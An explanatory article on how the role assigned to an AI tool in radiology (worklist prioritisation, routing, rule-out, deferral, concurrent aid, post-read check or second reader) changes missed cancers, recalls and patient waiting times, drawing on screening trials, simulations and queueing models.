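# AI triage and AI second reading in radiology: how the tool's role changes clinical risk

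## What jobs can an AI tool do in a radiology department?

Radiology is the medical specialty that diagnoses disease from images such as X-rays, mammograms (breast X-rays), and CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. A radiologist examines, or "reads", each scan and writes a report. An AI tool for radiology is software that analyses the same images and gives higher scores to scans that look more like disease. Departments want these tools because demand for scans keeps growing and experienced readers are scarce.

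An AI tool gives a scan a score, and someone has to decide what that score triggers. It can change the scan's place in the queue, add an extra reader, remove the human reader altogether, or put a mark on the screen. These are different jobs, and one program can do several of them. A wrong score can therefore cause a delay in one department and leave a cancer unread in another.

### From the scanner to the worklist

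*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) divides a scan's path into nine stages, from the doctor's order through billing, scheduling and image acquisition to the worklist, interpretation, report and follow-up. The jobs that concern clinical risk most directly start after the images are acquired.

In a European screening programme, the mammography machine sends its images to the hospital's archive, and the scan joins the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. AI software can score the scan before anyone opens it, and the department can use the score for *prioritisation*, which changes the order of the worklist while a radiologist still reads every scan. MammoSightAI, a breast tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in May 2026, does this job. According to Innolitics' *MammoSightAI* (2026), a copy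 of the FDA record, the software tags some mammograms "Suspicious" and leaves the others untagged, and radiologists can sort their worklist by the tag.

A delay of a few hours matters much more in emergency care than for a screening mammogram, where it rarely makes a difference. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) lists bleeding inside the skull, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung) and collapsed lung as typical targets for prioritisation.

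### How many people read the scan

In US breast screening, one radiologist reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, the mammogram goes to arbitration, where one or more further readers decide. The woman either receives a letter saying her result is normal or is called back for further tests, which is known as a recall.

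Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging, distinguish independent double reading from reading by consensus. They also note that double reading in Skåne, in southern Sweden, is unblinded as standard, meaning the second reader can see the first reader's conclusion. All forms of double reading find more cancers than a single read but take about twice the reading time, which explains why there are so many proposals in breast screening to let software limit how much human reading each exam gets.

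The mildest of these is *routing*, in which AI decides how many radiologists read a scan. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used it. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the protocol. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so every scan had a human reader. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the image, so MASAI's results reflect the combined effect of routing and a visible reading aid.

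*Rule-out* goes further, because no radiologist reads a scan that the AI classes as normal. Dahlblom and colleagues, in one of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, simulated this on 14,772 Swedish screening exams. In the simulation, scans that the AI scored 3 or below had no reader. They chose that cut-off in advance to remove about half of all scans from radiologists' reading, so it reflects a workload target as much as a medical judgement.

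In *deferral*, AI decides only the scans it scores very low or very high, and passes the uncertain ones to radiologists. Lauritzen and colleagues simulated a version of this on 114,421 Danish mammography screens. Scores below 5 counted as normal, scores above 9.989 led straight to recall, and two radiologists read everything in between. Deferral thus combines rule-out with automatic recall, in which a programme calls a woman back although no radiologist has looked at her mammogram.

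In the rule-out and deferral studies in the review, AI would have removed between about 20% and 70% of scans from the radiologists' workload. All of these studies were computer simulations using past screening exams, so no woman's scan went unread.

### During the read and after it

If our mammogram does reach a radiologist, the department can show her the AI output while she reads, as marks on the image, a heat map or a score. The AI is then a *concurrent aid*, and the decision stays entirely with her. A Spanish and a US study in the same review used AI this way, and neither required a recall at any particular score. In chest imaging, DeepTek CXR Analyzer highlights suspicious regions in the lungs, their lining and the heart. Its FDA record, reproduced by Innolitics, describes it as a "concurrent reading aid". The obvious worry is automation bias, the habit of following an AI output that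 is wrong, including when the AI flags nothing on an abnormal scan.

The department can also withhold the AI output until the radiologist has recorded a provisional opinion. This is a *post-read check*, and it shows her whether the software has marked something she passed over. In another form, software compares the radiologist's written report with the AI findings and raises an alert only where the two differ. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also describes a screening version, used after two radiologists have finished their double reading and agreed not to recall. If the AI then flags the scan, it goes to an arbitrator, so the software can add recalls but cannot cancel any.

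### The second read and arbitration

One radiologist has now read the mammogram, and double reading requires a second opinion. If AI supplies it, the software is an *independent second reader*, meaning that its opinion counts as one of the two reads. The radiologist can dismiss advice from a concurrent aid, but a disagreement with an independent second reader has consequences even if the software's opinion doesn't convince her.

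The effect of the AI's vote depends on the rule for disagreements. In most of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues place in this group, a human arbitrates when the AI and the radiologist differ. Two of the studies simulated a rule without arbitration, in which either opinion is enough for a recall. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested a more cautious design, in which the AI counts as second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist. Otherwise, a second radiologist reads the scan as before.

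The effect of replacing one reader with AI also depends on which reader is replaced. In the Danish data behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when AI took the second reader's place.

### Two words with several meanings

"Triage" is the most inconsistently used term in this literature. For CADt, the US regulatory class for software that flags and prioritises scans but gives no diagnosis, it means reordering the reading queue. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". In MASAI, triage means fewer readers for most scans. FDA also uses the word for software that is meant to take scans out of the queue. Its 2022 guidance on detection software defines "computer-triage" devices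 as systems that reduce or eliminate some part of the care a clinician now provides, such as a program that picks out normal MRI scans so that no clinician needs to review them.

Pooled results can also mix different jobs under the word "triage". Sossavi and colleagues pooled five "triage" studies and found 11% fewer recalls, with cancer detection about the same as under conventional reading. Two of the studies simulated rule-out, two simulated deferral, and the fifth, MASAI, used routing. None studied prioritisation, so a hospital cannot cite the result to support buying software that sorts its worklist, although such software is also marketed as "triage".

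"Second read" can also mean different jobs. Innolitics (2021) reproduces the FDA record of a Samsung program that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays and aids the physician "as a second reader". That program checks the physician's work, but its output doesn't count as a separate reading. In breast screening, "second read" usually means that the software's output does count as one. The order can also be reversed. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* describes AI as an "independent first reader" that in effect triages normal from suspicious exams, so a radiologist who reads after it is checking the AI.

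Giving each job its own name avoids most of the confusion. The table lists the labels that papers and regulators use for each job.

| Role | Who reads the scan | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | The usual number of radiologists | Triage and notification; worklist triage |
| Routing | One or two radiologists, depending on the score | Risk-allocation triage |
| Rule-out | Nobody if the score is low; otherwise the usual number | Gate-keeper triage; computer-triage |
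| Deferral | Nobody if the score is very low or very high; one or two radiologists in between | Decision referral |
| Concurrent aid | The usual number, with AI output in view | Concurrent overlay; decision support |
| Post-read check | The usual number, then another look if the AI output differs | Second reader; additional reader; safety net |
| Independent second reader | One radiologist, plus others if the AI disagrees | Independent reader; supporting reader |

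### What each US device class may show

US regulators sort these products into four classes by their output. The class names all start with CAD, for computer-aided (or computer-assisted), and they appear throughout the research literature, including work from outside the United States.

| Class | What the radiologist may see | Limits in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| CADt (triage) | A notice or priority flag for the whole scan | No marks on any location in the image; no scan leaves the queue |
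| CADe (detection) | Marks or highlights on suspicious regions | No triage, no recommended diagnosis, no replacement of the radiologist's review |
| CADx (diagnosis) | An assessment of a lesion, such as a probability of cancer | The clinician makes the diagnosis and decides on care |
| CADe/x (both) | The location of a finding and an assessment of it | No replacement for the clinician's complete review |

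CADt software has the tightest limits. FDA's *Product Classification* allows it to share no results from its image analysis beyond the triage or notification. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan knows that the software detected something suspicious but has to find it herself.

Products in the same device class can have different roles. DeepTek CXR Analyzer and the Samsung nodule program are both CADe products, but DeepTek's is for use during the read and Samsung's is a second reader. None of the four descriptions covers rule-out, since each leaves the reading of the scan to a clinician.

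Mammography used computer-aided detection long before the current generation of AI. The FDA kept this software in class III, its strictest category, for nearly 20 years and moved it to class II in 2020 (FDA, *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, 2020). The agency cited ten years without a medical device report about these products. This is weak reassurance, because a radiologist who missed a cancer that the software had not marked would have had little reason to file a report.

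### How to measure whether the AI is right

The software has an error rate whatever its role, and an example shows how to describe it. If a programme screens 10,000 women and 50 of them have breast cancer, the *prevalence* (the share of scans with the disease) is 0.5%, which Sossavi and colleagues give as typical of European programmes that screen every two years. The example uses the accuracy in MammoSightAI's FDA record, a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 95.0%, with results rounded to whole women.

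| | AI flags the scan | AI does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No cancer | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased scans that the software flags, here 45 of 50. *Specificity* is the share of healthy scans that it does not flag, here 9,452 of 9,950, or about 95%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged scans that show disease, here 45 of 543, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve flags are therefore false alarms, despite the high specificity.

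The reason is prevalence. If the same software processes 10,000 scans from a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, it flags 1,796 of the 2,000 sick patients and 400 of the 8,000 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is now 82%. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, which may not be true. The FDA record is based on 1,019 past mammograms. A radiologist's experience of a tool, and probably her patience with it, will depend heavily on how common the disease is where she works.

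Sensitivity and specificity depend on the *threshold*, the score above which a scan is flagged. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Routing and deferral may need more than one threshold because they divide the scale into bands. Small changes in the threshold can matter. In another of the reviewed studies, Elhakim and colleagues simulated AI as an independent second reader on 257,671 Danish screens at two thresholds, about 9.57 and 9.71 on a ten-point scale. At the higher threshold, recalls fell from 3.36% to 2.71% of women, and cancers found fell from 5.53 to 5.13 per 1,000. That is 6.5 fewer recalls and 0.4 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women, and the software cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

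Product records often include the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. MammoSightAI's AUC is 0.963. A high AUC is desirable, but it does not depend on a threshold, and patients are affected by the errors that occur at the particular thresholds their department uses.

In screening, nobody knows on the day how many cancers the readers missed, so many studies report the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens. This rate does not count missed cancers. Those are found later, some of them as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screening round. Six of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed counted only the cancers found at screening. This is a serious gap for rule-out in particular, because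 a cancer in a scan that nobody read can only be found later.

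## If the AI stays the same, does changing its role change the errors?

In an invented example, a department has 10,000 scans to read, 100 of which show disease. Its radiologist has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, so on her own she finds 85 of the diseased scans, misses 15, and calls 495 healthy scans abnormal. The department buys an AI tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, which flags 90 of the diseased scans and 990 of the healthy ones. The example assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is as likely to miss a diseased scan the radiologist finds as one she misses. It changes only the AI's role and keeps its threshold the same.

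With prioritisation, the radiologist still reads every scan and still misses 15 diseased patients. The 10 diseased patients the AI fails to flag wait longer, because the radiologist reads the flagged scans first.

With rule-out, nobody reads the 8,920 scans that the AI leaves unflagged, and 10 of those show disease. The radiologist reads the other 1,080, which include 90 that show disease. She misses 15% of those 90, or 13.5 on average, for a total of 23.5 missed. But she reads 89% fewer scans, and her false alarms fall from 495 to about 50 because most healthy scans never reach her.

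With a post-read check, the radiologist reads every scan, and the AI then alerts her to each one that it flagged and she called normal. It flags 13.5 of her 15 misses. If she accepts every correct alert, 1.5 diseased scans remain missed. If she accepts half, 8.25 do. The AI also flags 10% of the 9,405 healthy scans that she correctly called normal, so she has to review about 940 false alerts to find the 13.5 correct ones. That is about 70 false alerts for each correct one, which would probably strain her patience.

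The AI made the same 10 misses and 990 false alarms each time, but the department missed from 1.5 to 23.5 diseased scans.

### When the AI and the radiologist miss the same scans

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the AI's errors are independent of the radiologist's, which is probably wrong. Suppose instead that the AI finds only half of the 15 scans the radiologist misses, or 7.5. Its sensitivity is still 90%, so it must find 82.5 of the 85 that she finds.

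With the post-read check, the radiologist now misses 7.5 diseased scans even if she accepts every correct alert. The check helps only when the AI detects disease that she missed, and there are fewer such scans than before. If the false alerts don't change, she also gets about 125 of them for every useful alert.

Rule-out now leaves only 17.5 missed. It causes harm when the AI misses a scan that the radiologist would have caught. This accounted for 8.5 of the AI's 10 misses when the errors were independent, but it accounts for only 2.5 when they overlap, because the radiologist would have missed the other 7.5 anyway.

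| Role | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if the AI finds half of the radiologist's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation | 15 | 15 |
| Rule-out | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Post-read check, every correct alert accepted | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Post-read check, half of correct alerts accepted | 8.25 | 11.25 |

Let R be the number of diseased scans the radiologist misses, A the number the AI misses, and B the number both miss. Rule-out misses R + A − B scans, because a diseased scan gets through if either of them fails. A post-read check with perfect acceptance misses B, because a scan gets through only if both fail. The two totals always add up to R + A, which is 25 in this example, so each extra shared miss means one fewer missed scan with rule-out and one more with the post-read check. At the extreme, when all 10 of the AI's misses are among the radiologist's 15, rule-out misses 15 scans, the same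 number she would miss alone, and the post-read check misses at least 10.

Overlap is still undesirable, since a patient whose disease both readers miss is no better off. But to predict the effect of either role, a department needs to know B as well as the two sensitivity figures.

### How often real misses coincide

In double reading, "independent" means that neither radiologist sees the other's opinion, but their errors can still coincide. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that a difficult cancer is difficult for any reader. Two radiologists who never confer will therefore often miss the same one.

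AI seems to miss some of the same cancers as human readers. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers that a double-reading programme had missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing such errors, cites that work as evidence of a "partly shared blind spot".

Four other datasets allow a rough estimate of its size. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) used the 257,671 Danish screens mentioned earlier. Frazer and colleagues used 149,105 screening exams from Victoria, Australia. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (Seker, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2024) covers 105 cancers from a programme in Istanbul. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in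 Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers in the other breast of women who had already had breast cancer. If errors were independent, the two percentages in each row of the table would be about equal.

| Study | Cancers radiologists found: share the AI flagged | Cancers radiologists missed: share the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Elhakim and colleagues | 79% of 1,479 | 25% of 562 |
| Frazer and colleagues | 93% of 1,042 | 42% of 287 |
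| Seker and colleagues | 84% of 68 | 51% of 37 |
| *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* | 84% of 243 | 31% of 211 |

In the Australian row, the AI flags the top-scoring 10% of scans, which is close to the threshold in the invented example. At that threshold, rule-out would miss about 76 cancers that the radiologists found, and a post-read check would flag about 121 that they missed. If the AI's errors were independent of the radiologists' and its overall sensitivity were the same, those numbers would be about 190 and 235. Because the AI and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, rule-out does less harm and the post-read check does less good, as in the arithmetic above.

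In the study of survivors, radiologists and the AI both found 205 of the 454 cancers, the AI alone found 66, radiologists alone found 38, and neither found 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85.

Three of the four rows count mainly interval cancers as the radiologists' misses. This probably exaggerates the blind spot, because some interval cancers show no sign on the screening mammogram. According to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, reviewers typically class only 20–25% of interval cancers as having visible features that the radiologists missed. In the paper's own Australian sample, expert reviewers put 5 of 12 interval cancers in that class, and the AI gave all five its highest score. Five cases are very few, but AI may catch more of the visible cancers that radiologists miss than the table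 suggests. The number of cancers left undetected after both reads is the same however the interval cancers are classed.

When their errors do not coincide, the AI and the radiologists seem to miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. A programme that replaces a reader with AI could therefore miss as many cancers as before, but in different women. When Elhakim and colleagues set one of the AI's thresholds to match the first reader's sensitivity, the AI and the first reader each found 1,301 cancers, but the AI's total included 100 more interval cancers and 100 fewer of the cancers that routine screening had found.

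Studies can also go wrong by leaving out the cancers that radiologists miss. Seker and colleagues simulated a rule-out workflow in which the AI dismissed scans with a score of 1 or below and a single radiologist read the rest. They reported that this workflow would find 100 of the 105 cancers, which is all but the five that the AI dismissed. That figure assumes the single radiologist would miss none of the remaining cancers, but the programme's radiologists, working in pairs, had found only 67 of those 100. Unless radiologists read better than they did before, rule-out cannot find more cancers than they found without it.

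*Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not require studies to count the cases that the software and the radiologist both get wrong. Most papers therefore report how often the software is wrong but not how often the radiologist makes an error on the same case.

### Which reader the AI replaces

Three studies have each tested one AI product in several roles on the same mammograms. The Danish study, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, ran commercial software on 249,402 screens from 2014 to 2018, which included 2,033 cancers. It then worked out what would have happened if the software had replaced the first reader, the second reader, or both readers for some scans.

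The first two scenarios used the same software and threshold, so they come close to a controlled experiment on roles. With AI replacing the first reader, the programme would have found 6.09 cancers per 1,000 screens, compared with 6.03 with two radiologists, and its accuracy showed no statistically detectable change. With AI replacing the second reader, the programme would have found 5.91 per 1,000, and sensitivity fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The two scenarios differ by roughly 45 cancers over the whole sample.

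The gap comes from the readers, since the second scenario removed the more experienced reader from each pair. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* notes that earlier simulations of this kind did not report which reader had more experience, which makes their results hard to apply to any particular clinic. Both scenarios cut human reads by just under half but sent about one more scan in every 100 to arbitration, because the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed more often than two radiologists did.

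Frazer and colleagues compared five pathways in Australia, using their own AI. Reading alone, the AI had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 66.3% for the average single radiologist and 79.8% for the full system of two readers plus an arbitrator. When the AI replaced one of the two readers, chosen at random for each scan, the system's sensitivity rose to 82.3%, a better result than either Danish replacement. A likely reason is that the Australian AI was stronger than the typical reader it replaced, whereas the Danish researchers set their software's threshold to match the first readers' specificity.

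The AI would have been a poor arbitrator, though, as it did worse than the average human arbitrator on the same scans. The human arbitrators in Victoria found 97.5% of the cancers in the cases sent to them, but also recalled many healthy women. Frazer and colleagues conclude that the AI belongs in a junior role, where a human can still overrule it.

### Taking readers away

The third Danish scenario was deferral, which the paper calls triage. The AI cleared women with scores below 3.36 out of 100, recalled those with scores above about 95, and left the rest to the original double reading. Sensitivity rose by 1.3 percentage points, and cancers found rose to 6.14 per 1,000. The researchers had chosen the thresholds so that every scenario would save about half of the reads. According to RSNA, this scenario reduced workload the most, by 49.7%, but we can learn little about the roles from such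 small differences in workload.

They also chose the thresholds on the same scans they used for the test, which they acknowledge can make the AI look better than it is. Frazer and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their thresholds on a separate set of 49,796 exams, and deferral still performed better than double reading. The table shows their results for three roles.

| Outcome in 149,105 exams | Two readers and arbitrator | AI replaces one reader | Deferral | Routing |
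|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.8% | 82.3% | 81.7% | 77.2% |
| Cancers missed | 268 | 235 | 243 | 303 |
| Healthy women recalled | 5,861 | 5,507 | 5,082 | 6,286 |
| Human reads | 308,091 | 160,132 | 59,453 | 166,292 |
| Of which arbitrations | 9,881 | 11,027 | 3,173 | 2,276 |

Rule-out did badly in the invented example, but deferral finds more cancers than double reading because it automatically recalls women with very high scores, including some whom two radiologists would have sent home.

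That gain is less certain than it looks. If the AI would have recalled a woman who later developed an interval cancer, the simulation counts her cancer as found, but she was never recalled, and further tests at that point might have found nothing. In all three Danish scenarios, the AI-supported programme found more of the interval cancers but fewer of the cancers that routine screening had found. The losses are more certain than the gains because radiologists had diagnosed those cancers at the time.

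Routing did worst in the Australian simulation. The AI sent the 90% of exams with the lowest scores to one radiologist and the other 10% to the usual two. This saved almost as many reads as replacing a reader, but compared with double reading, the programme found 35 fewer cancers and recalled 425 more healthy women. The AI's score determined only how many radiologists read each exam. When a radiologist read alone, there was no second reader to catch a missed cancer or arbitrator to overturn a false alarm.

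Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial could see AI output, but those in this version of the simulation could not, so the result applies only to routing without a reading aid.

### Adding a check while removing a reader

The UK's GEMINI evaluation is the only one of the three in which radiologists acted on the AI's findings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) covers 10,889 women who attended routine screening in Scotland's Grampian region in 2023. The researchers assessed 17 prespecified workflows. Only one ran live from start to finish, and the others were wholly or partly simulated.

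In the live workflow, the AI checked cases after ordinary double reading. If the radiologists decided against recall but the AI flagged the case, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed it with the AI's marks visible. The panel reviewed 1,345 women's cases and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the check increased the number found by 10.4%.

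That is about 120 alerts without a diagnosed cancer for each alert with one, much closer to the invented example with overlapping errors (125 to 1) than to the one with independent errors (70 to 1). The resemblance is partly luck, because the invented department had one reader and GEMINI had at least two. Some of the women the panel did not recall may also turn out to have cancer, but de Vries and colleagues did not yet have the three years of follow-up that would show this.

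In one simulated workflow, the AI replaced the second radiologist as second reader whenever it agreed with the first. In a more cautious version, it did so only when the AI and the first radiologist both said that no recall was needed. The study's terms for these workflows are "triage" and "triage negatives", although a human still reads every scan and the AI never decides alone.

| AI's job in GEMINI | Cancers found, against routine | Recalls | Human reads |
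|---|---|---|---|
| Post-read check (live) | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| Second reader when it agrees with the first (simulated) | 1 fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Second reader when both say no recall (simulated) | Same | −12.2% | −37% |
| Post-read check, plus second reader when both say no recall (part live) | 11 more | −0.8% | −19% to −31% |

The rows also differ in threshold, so they isolate the effect of the role less cleanly than the first two Danish scenarios. The pattern still makes sense, because a post-read check can only add recalls, so it could not have reduced the number of cancers found and had to create extra work. The cautious second-reader version can only remove recalls, because it skips the second radiologist on scans where she might have raised a concern. It would lose a cancer only if the first radiologist and the AI both missed it and the second radiologist caught it. At the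 chosen threshold, this happened with none of the 106 cancers that routine screening found, but that is too few cancers to rule out an occasional loss.

The researchers' preferred workflow combines the two jobs. Using the AI as a second reader reduces the workload, and the post-read check then adds some of it back. The often-quoted 31% reduction assumes that one person reviews each alert. The real panel had two or three members, which would lower the reduction to 25% or 19%. It is not known whether a single reviewer would have found the same 11 cancers.

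Press coverage described the results more favorably than the paper did. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored reprint of the press release, describes most of the extra cancers as "invasive and high grade". Seven of the 11 were invasive, but only four were high grade, and three of those were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue.

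The figures also leave out women whose mammograms the AI could not assess. The software excluded 1,260 exams, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use, and an IT fault kept another 4,992 from reaching it. A programme would still need a full double-reading service for the excluded women, so its overall gains would be smaller.

### What happens if radiologists follow the AI

Most of these results assume that a radiologist makes the same decision whether or not AI is involved. Frazer and colleagues tried to relax that assumption in further simulations, where radiologists who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in a fixed share of cases, from 0% to 50%. In three versions, radiologists switched regardless of who was right, only when the AI was right, or only when it was wrong. The researchers call switching regardless of who was right "automation bias", which is broader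 than the term's usual meaning.

In this model, a single radiologist who leans towards the AI's answer improves, even if she does so blindly, because the AI is more accurate than the average reader. The same habit is harmful in an arbitrator. She catches nearly every cancer that reaches her, so when she defers to a less sensitive AI, she dismisses some cancers that she would otherwise have recalled. In the system where AI replaced one reader, arbitrators would have had to defer to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements before the system's sensitivity fell below that of ordinary double reading.

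Routing depended most on the radiologists' judgement. If they accepted half of the AI's correct suggestions and none of its wrong ones, the system's sensitivity was 3.4 percentage points above that of double reading. If they accepted half of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, it was 6.7 points below. Accepting 15% of the correct ones was enough to match double reading. No real radiologist follows only good advice or only bad advice, but these extreme cases show that the simulation cannot rank routing against the other roles without data on how radiologists will behave.

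The model also represents readers' behaviour crudely. It applies one switching rate to every disagreement, although a radiologist is surely more likely to dismiss a mark on an obviously benign calcification than one on a faint distortion. The simulation also leaves out two effects that Frazer and colleagues acknowledge: readers would probably respond to the score itself, and deferral and routing change how common cancer is among the scans people read.

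Arbitration is another weak point, because replacing a reader with AI creates disagreements that never occurred in real life, so there are no real decisions to reuse. The Danish and Australian researchers both simulated an arbitrator who was right as often as the real ones. But that accuracy was measured on scans that two radiologists had disagreed on. Scans that a radiologist and an AI disagree on may be easier or harder, and an arbitrator who knows that one opinion came from software may weigh it differently.

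GEMINI avoided part of this problem because its senior readers actually reviewed the AI's alerts, but the problem remained in its second-reader workflows. The first radiologist in GEMINI knew that a colleague would read every scan after her. If she knew that software would usually take that colleague's place, she might read more carefully or start to rely on the software. De Vries and colleagues also note that their simulations assume a lighter workload leaves accuracy unchanged, although a less tired reader might well do better.

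Replacing the first reader with AI also changes staffing, because the clinic has to decide who does the one remaining human read. The Danish result in favour of this replacement depends on a roster in which the second reader was usually the senior one. If a clinic shares the remaining read among all its radiologists, junior staff will do some of the reads that seniors did in the Danish data, and the programme could lose the advantage that made the replacement look safe.

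## Who waits longer when AI reorders the reading list?

In the invented department, the 10 diseased patients whose scans the AI did not flag waited longer because of prioritisation. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives an estimate of the extra wait.

### A queue with one radiologist

Suppose that scans arrive at random and one radiologist reads them, finishing each before she starts the next. Her reading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of S minutes, so many reads are short and a few are very long. Her *load*, ρ, is the share of her working time that she spends reading, and ρ₁ is the share that she spends reading flagged scans.

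If the radiologist reads in order of arrival, she is busy with probability ρ when a new scan arrives, and she then needs S more minutes on average to finish her current read. That is as long as an average full read, even though she has already started, because a scan is more likely to arrive during a long read than a short one. The new scan also has to wait for those already in the queue, which brings its mean wait to ρS/(1−ρ).

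With AI, a flagged scan waits for the read in progress and then only for flagged scans that arrived earlier, so its mean wait is ρS/(1−ρ₁). An unflagged scan waits for everything already in the queue and for any flagged scans that arrive while it waits, so its mean wait is ρS/((1−ρ₁)(1−ρ)). *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (FDA researchers Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives more general equations, which reduce to these when there is one AI tool and every type of scan takes equally long to read.

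If a radiologist takes an average of 10 minutes to read a scan and is busy 80% of the time (a load of 0.8), patients wait 40 minutes on average without AI. If the AI flags 15% of scans (a flagged load of 0.12) and those are read first, flagged patients wait an average of 9.1 minutes and unflagged patients wait 45.5.

The average wait across all patients is still 40 minutes, because reordering the list gives the radiologist no extra time. Flagged patients each wait about 31 minutes less, while unflagged patients, who outnumber them five or six to one, each wait about 5.5 minutes longer.

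This looks worthwhile if most of the sick patients are flagged. With a sensitivity of 90%, patients with the disease wait 12.7 minutes on average. Out of every ten, nine wait 9 minutes, and the one the AI misses waits 45, longer than she would have without the AI. A department that tracks only the average for confirmed disease will see a large improvement and overlook her longer wait.

The gain depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. Throughout the table, the reading time is 10 minutes and the AI flags 15% of cases.

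| Load | Mean wait without AI | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 min | 5.4 min | 10.8 min |
| 80% | 40.0 min | 9.1 min | 45.5 min |
| 95% | 190.0 min | 11.1 min | 221.6 min |

In the quiet department, there is usually no queue, so the AI shortens a flagged patient's wait by less than five minutes. At a load of 95%, it shortens her wait by three hours, but everyone else waits half an hour longer.

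If the department lowers the threshold until the AI flags half of all scans, flagged patients at 80% load wait 13.3 minutes and the others wait 66.7. If the AI flags every scan, everyone is back to 40 minutes. Lowering the threshold moves some sick patients to the front, but any sick patients who remain unflagged wait longer.

A radiologist could also interrupt her current reading whenever a flagged scan arrives. Flagged patients would then wait 1.4 minutes and the others 46.8 minutes, counting the interruptions. This calculation leaves out the time she needs to return to the interrupted scan and any mistakes she makes in doing so.

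All these figures assume that the flags don't change her reading speed. If dealing with the AI adds one minute to every read, her load rises from 80% to 88% and the average wait doubles to 81 minutes.

### A test in a working hospital

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) compared real waits with a queueing model in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, a joint study by the FDA and the University of Chicago. They collected 11,252 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism from one academic hospital, 4,694 from before it installed an AI triage tool (Aidoc's BriefCase) and 6,558 from afterwards. For the 1,683 scans that showed an embolism, they compared turnaround times before and after installation. Turnaround time here means the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

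The researchers also ran QuCAD, a program that FDA scientists wrote to simulate a reading queue with and without an AI tool. Its inputs are the tool's accuracy, the prevalence of the disease, the rate at which scans arrive, the reading times and the number of radiologists. The table gives mean times in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the observed savings.

| | Before AI | After AI | Saved | QuCAD prediction |
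|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 am to 5 pm | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The time saving was statistically significant in working hours but not off-hours, which fits the arithmetic above. These radiologists received a new scan, of any type, every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes off-hours. With three radiologists and a mean reading time of just over six minutes, the load was about 95% in working hours and 64% off-hours.

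The agreement with QuCAD is weaker evidence than it appears because the number of radiologists reading is unknown. The timestamps did not show it, and staff said there were typically three or four. Thompson and colleagues ran the model with two to five, and the predictions in the table assume three at all hours. With a fourth radiologist in working hours, QuCAD predicts almost no saving. With one fewer radiologist off-hours and slightly slower arrivals, it predicts a saving of nearly an hour. The study therefore supports the general claim that benefit depends on load, but it only weakly tests whether QuCAD can predict how many minutes a hospital will save.

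The before-and-after design is another weakness, since anything else that changed at the hospital could have affected the times. Judging by the lengths of the two periods, the AI was introduced around the end of 2019, so nearly all of the "after" scans date from the COVID-19 pandemic.

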